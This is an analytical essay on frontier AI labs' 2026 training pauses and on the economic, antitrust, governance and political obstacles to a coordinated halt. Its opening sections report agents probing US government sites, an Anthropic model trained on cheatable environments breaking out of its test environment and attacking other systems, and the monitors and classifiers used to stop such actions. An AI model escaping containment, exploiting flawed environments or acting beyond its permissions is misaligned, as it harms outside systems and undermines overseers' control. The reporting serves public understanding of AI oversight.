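OpenAI paused again in September, this time suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models, according to the Chinese report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026). The pause did not cover older models. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need to pause again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

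OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That count starts on September 20, the day of the incident that led to the halt. Condon put the decision to stop on September 25, which would make the halt about half as long. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had ended the halt after tightening security and cutting off internet access during frontier training (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

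The incident was also an early test of what the first halt had achieved. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person stepped in three minutes later, but ending the task took two and a half hours, according to 吴. The company detected the problem quickly, which it had failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in, but its network controls still failed. Ending the task also took much longer than would be expected under the August rules, unless staff had suspended the agent earlier.

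### Anthropic's halt

Anthropic disclosed its own halt on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks it had stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, to train unreleased models. It had also paused external tests of those models' hacking abilities and, briefly, its internal tests. By the end of August most reinforcement learning was running again, with a new classifier that blocked suspicious actions. Some environments still needed human review.

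Anthropic had already shifted a good deal of effort to safety that spring. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Every team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

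An experiment suggests that the repairs mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly. Fixing environments therefore seems a better use of a pause than just waiting, though the repairs still missed some flawed ones.

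| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; some Astra work | Training, evaluation and tool use for the latest models | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; some hacking tests |
| Continued | Smaller runs, safety tests and products | Work on older models | Lower-risk reinforcement learning |
| Length | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | 11 days by one count | Several weeks; longer for some environments |
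| Ended by | Better isolation and monitoring | Tighter security and no internet access | A new classifier and reviews |
| Next major release | GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November | Claude Opus 5.5, September |

### How rivals reacted

On August 14, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Four days later, OpenAI announced its two-week halt. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. Anthropic did not publicly follow OpenAI's example at first.

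Anthropic's disclosure two weeks later made its August 14 statement look odd, since some of its training had probably been on hold at the time. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company told Axios it had stopped some environments to add monitoring and harden its test systems. The two statements can be reconciled, because Anthropic could do that without halting a whole model. But anyone who read only the August 14 statement would have thought work was proceeding more normally than it was.

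Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" for the pauses. The statement is unlikely to have prompted OpenAI's first steps, because the company took them immediately after the break-in and the statement came out days after the break-in became public. It may have encouraged both companies to announce what they had done and to call it pacing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested another pressure on OpenAI, telling Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

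Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's halt. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accused the labs of claiming to support a coordinated slowdown while they kept training and releasing models.

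Adler's point about verification is strong, because rivals could not easily have matched these halts even if they had wanted to. A company that would stop only if others stopped needs to know promptly when they stop and restart. OpenAI announced its two-week halt after it was over, and Anthropic disclosed its own after most of the work had resumed. OpenAI restarted training about three weeks before the public learned that its September halt had ended.

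Altman talked in September about a voluntary joint pause, but none had happened by early December. President Trump told reporters that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared limits on capability instead of a pause.

### The written promises to stop

Both companies had written rules about when to stop, and neither set of rules predicted very well what they did in August.

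Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models become more dangerous. From 2023, Anthropic promised in the policy to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. In February 2026, it stopped promising to delay dangerous work unilaterally if it lacks a significant lead over its rivals.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping unilaterally would not help anyone. The company had hoped that governments would turn promises like its own into rules for everyone, but governments had moved slowly. It replaced the old promise with regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals.

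Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when rivals are close behind, which is when the new policy no longer requires a delay. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

The August halt shows that Anthropic will still stop some work when no promise requires it to. But the halt was partial, lasted a few weeks, and came while its main rival was also slowing down, so Anthropic gave up much less than it would have in the kind of halt the old promise covered. The August halt is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if safety required stopping for a year.

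Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, a model with "high" capabilities needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capabilities also needs them during development. The 2025 version still requires OpenAI to halt further development of a critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards.

Astra was the first real test of this rule. Forlini says the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the critical threshold, but OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. It could reasonably argue that it had now specified the safeguards, so work that met them could continue. The rule led to a real delay, but OpenAI wrote the standard, decided when it had met it, and then announced that it would revise the framework.

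OpenAI's rules also let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must disclose this publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Whether the frontier slowed

In November OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss (lower is better). This was another step the company could take without politics, though it had a fairly large drawback. Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

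METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the figures for 13 models against their release dates, starting with GPT-3.5. They then fitted two straight lines to the points, leaving out an internal model:

- From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year.
- After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

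OpenAI's pretraining was thus improving unusually fast in the year of its pauses. But the data don't rule out an effect from the pauses, because OpenAI mainly stopped reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect, as Kaplan pointed out. A long halt to reinforcement learning could therefore limit what models can do without affecting these figures.

Even a halt to pretraining would be hard to see if it lasted only two weeks. At the faster rate, the missing progress would be:

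0.156 × 2/52 ≈ 0.006

The 13 models span about four years, an average of one every four months. A two-week halt would fall between two points on the chart, and normal variation in release dates could hide it.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. The blogger gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the acceleration is partly a catch-up and should fade, and a flatter curve in 2027 might not be due to a pause.

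Tests of finished models do reflect reinforcement learning. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. That month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. This was five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so two weeks of lost progress would be about half a point.

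These measures show no sign that the frontier slowed, but they would probably have missed a delay this short. Better evidence would come from comparing the training schedule each company had before a halt with what it did afterwards. OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how long the delays were.

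## What stops one chief executive from halting the race

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to stop training and when to start again. A chief executive who wanted the whole industry to stop for a year would have much less freedom. Rivals could keep training, antitrust law makes a joint stop risky, and directors, investors and governments can all interfere.

### How much time one company can gain

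If the leading company stops and the others carry on exactly as before, the frontier stands still only until the second company catches up:

longest delay = (leader's score − runner-up's score) ÷ points gained per year

Epoch AI's index provides an example. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, against an earlier record of 169, and the record had been rising by about 14 points a year:

(174 − 169) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 years, or just over four months

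Fable came out on November 9. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. So if Anthropic had never trained Fable, the world would have had a model about as capable roughly a week later. The four-month figure compares Fable with the best model OpenAI had already released, but OpenAI had a better one almost ready. A company in second place would gain no time by stopping, and outsiders can easily misjudge how much the company in first place could gain, because every leading company has unreleased models.

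The calculation also assumes that the halt changes nothing at the other companies. But researchers who want to keep building frontier models might leave for a rival, and customers might follow. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models and could use the spare capacity. If this sped up the runner-up by 10%, to 15.4 points a year, the runner-up would close the five-point gap in just under four months. A little over three and a half years after the halt, the frontier would be further ahead than if the leader had never stopped.

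A halt could also slow rivals down. Some developers train their models on the leader's outputs and would have less to copy. The leader might also persuade a rival's staff or a government by publishing good evidence of danger. Nobody has measured how large these effects would be.

### Two kinds of race

Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the other does. In each cell of the table, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. The exact numbers are arbitrary.

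| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to continue or stop. If B stops, A's payoff is 4 for continuing and 3 for stopping. If B continues, A's payoff is 1 for continuing and 0 for stopping. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Proof that B has stopped doesn't help, because A still gains by continuing. A will stop only if the penalty for continuing is large enough.

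The labs may instead be in an assurance game, in which each would rather stop if it could be sure the others would too. This is plausible if a company values avoiding the dangers of a race more than winning it.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks B will stop with probability *p*. Stopping is worth 4*p* to A and continuing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so stopping is better if *p* is above one half. If A had four rivals who all had to stop, and each decided independently, A would have to be about 84% sure of each one (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). Good verification could end this kind of race without any penalties.

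The executives' statements fit the assurance game. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. On September 12, the day Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to stop, and might say the same things to encourage them.

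Their behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because a company that distrusts its rivals continues in both games. A better test is whether a company accepts checks that would expose cheating. Anthropic's decision to admit METR is modest evidence that it is in the assurance game, and OpenAI's narrower agreements with its assessors are slightly weaker evidence. Mark Zuckerberg's hostility to the idea in July suggests that Meta may see the race differently. A single large developer that prefers to continue could lead the rest to continue too, so a lasting slowdown probably needs both verification and penalties for holdouts. Companies can arrange verification among themselves, but penalties are much harder without a government.

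### Whether a joint stop would be legal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause might also be, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

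Safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would make engineering dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and consequences for cheating, would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

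The antitrust risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed four versions of a scheme in which companies stop together after a failed test. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) assesses the antitrust risk of the four versions.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
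| Companies sign a contract to pause | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor | Lower than a direct contract, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| A law requires the pause | Very low, because companies are obeying the law |

There are also respectable arguments that a joint pause would be lawful. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because sports teams must agree on some restrictions to have a product. AI companies could argue that the public will accept frontier AI only if developers share some safety limits. Courts are wary of applying the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. The people at risk from a catastrophe are mostly not customers, so competition for customers may do little to protect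 them.

Antitrust experts disagree about how far these arguments go. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them about an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities. Several thought the existing rule of reason could deal with it. One said that, under the engineers' case, courts might not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. A short pause after a failed test would probably be easier to defend than a permanent limit on how fast every company's models may improve, because the permanent limit looks more like an ordinary limit on output.

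On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

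Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite the two statements as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's Chris Lehane then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

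The case looks fairly weak so far. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, and endorsing a slower pace isn't a promise to slow down. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, but OpenAI and Anthropic both released better models that autumn. Still, a successful suit would entitle a nationwide class of subscribers to three times their losses. Company lawyers may therefore advise against a real agreement even if they think they could defend it.

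### Ways to make a joint stop safer

The quickest remedy would be guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, asked the agencies to protect joint safety testing and technical standards. But even Abbott, a former FTC general counsel who worries that antitrust law deters useful cooperation, would not protect agreements that do nothing but limit output.

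Companies can also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but state attorneys general or subscribers could still sue. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing options leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is probably true of testing and incident reports, which raise fewer antitrust problems than a pause.

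Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add a narrow, temporary exception for restrictions tied to a specific danger. A 2015 law already exempts companies that share information about cyber threats, but a similar exemption for AI risks would cover only information sharing.

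An antitrust exemption has powerful opponents, although senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Josh Hawley said in September that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

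The agencies had sounded more open at other times. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he would consider "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He also stressed that his main job was to stop unlawful collaboration.

A government-run scheme would be the safest option. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed some threshold, the companies would not need an agreement. A weaker version already exists in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind Biden's reporting rule. It lets companies make voluntary agreements under federal supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. Companies could use it for a pause only if the administration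 wanted one.

### Why asking for a law is safer

Antitrust law lets competitors do much together in politics that it forbids in business. In the early 1950s, a group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public and officials against long-distance trucking. They helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued, but in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads, holding that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to campaign together for a law, even one meant to hurt their rivals.

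*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that the same protection covers efforts to influence executive-branch officials. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis could jointly ask Congress to cap the capability of every frontier model. The subscribers suing the executives' companies told the court they do not object to requests for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

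The legal protection for lobbying does not cover every tactic used to change the law. In 1983 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal, even though its purpose was to change the law. By the same reasoning, AI companies that agreed to stop training until Congress acted could be liable for the stoppage, even though the law would protect their lobbying.

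The doctrine may not cover private standards bodies either. Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private association to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to protect the scheme, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code. An industry-funded body like the one Hassabis proposes would have a stronger claim to protection if a federal agency granted its authority and approved its rules.

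### Who controls the company

Even if a halt were legal, a chief executive would need to keep his job long enough to carry it out. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board oversaw the non-profit that controlled the business, so it did not answer to shareholders and had full legal power to dismiss him.

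The board could not keep Altman out. Over the weekend, investors pressed for his return, and on Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that deal might have collapsed. By Wednesday, Altman was back and most of the board was leaving.

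The episode shows that a company whose main assets are its researchers and its access to computers can lose both within days. It doesn't show that staff would revolt against a safety pause, because a later review by a law firm concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Emmett Shear, the board's second choice of interim chief executive, had publicly favoured a drastic slowdown in AI development and held the job for about three days.

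Staff might now press for a slowdown instead of resisting one, since hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. Employees would probably support a temporary pause with a clear safety reason more than an open-ended halt that cut deeply into the value of their shares.

### Investors, data centres and share sales

Company law leaves some room for a halt. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general goes further by requiring its directors to consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board.

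Shareholders can sue if they think directors struck the balance badly, though courts generally accept an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest. To bring such a suit, shareholders must hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1 trillion, going public would cut the required holding from $20 billion to $2 million. So if Anthropic lists its shares, thousands more investors could challenge a long halt, even if few would win.

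Financial commitments could be a bigger obstacle than lawsuits. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Partners such as Oracle have borrowed heavily to build the data centres and need OpenAI's payments to cover their debts.

A company that stopped training could still use its computers to serve customers, so a pause of a few months need not ruin it. Over a year or more, customers might move to rivals with better models, and investors might refuse to provide the new money its growth plans assume. A long halt could also hurt people who own no shares in the company, and the chief executive who announced it could expect their anger. A record one-third of US wealth depends on shares tied to AI, according to Axios.

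### Pressure from the US government

The government has several ways to punish an AI company, including cancelling contracts, restricting exports and discouraging other companies from doing business with it. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows how quickly the government can use them. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline to agree and threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it.

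Anthropic did not give in. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would name the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures and found they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law, so Anthropic remained shut out of some military contracts while that case continued.

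The dispute was about how the military could use an existing model, not about slowing development. Still, a government that considers AI vital to national defence might treat a long halt as a similar refusal. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Nobody has tested whether the Act could force a company to train a model it considers too dangerous.

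President Trump has shown little sympathy for a slowdown. In September he rejected the executives' calls for regulation and asked why they wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", Huamani reported. Officials had restricted two companies' models that summer, so the administration is willing to delay a release when it sees a danger itself. But if a chief executive decided on his own to stop, the administration would have a reason to shift its contracts to his competitors.

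### Chinese and open-weight developers

Even a halt by every American company would gain only limited time if Chinese developers carried on. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May the US government's testing body, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. Both estimates predate the latest models. If they still held, a one-year American halt would leave Chinese companies ahead for the last four or five months.

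That assumes Chinese developers could keep up the same pace alone. They have fewer advanced chips, and US officials accuse several of them of training on American models' outputs. With no new American models to learn from, they might slow down as they approached the frontier. But engineers and investors who wanted faster progress might move to China.

Many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights, so people outside the companies can train them further. Axios reports that these models are catching up with American ones. If American developers stopped training, every copy already downloaded would still work.
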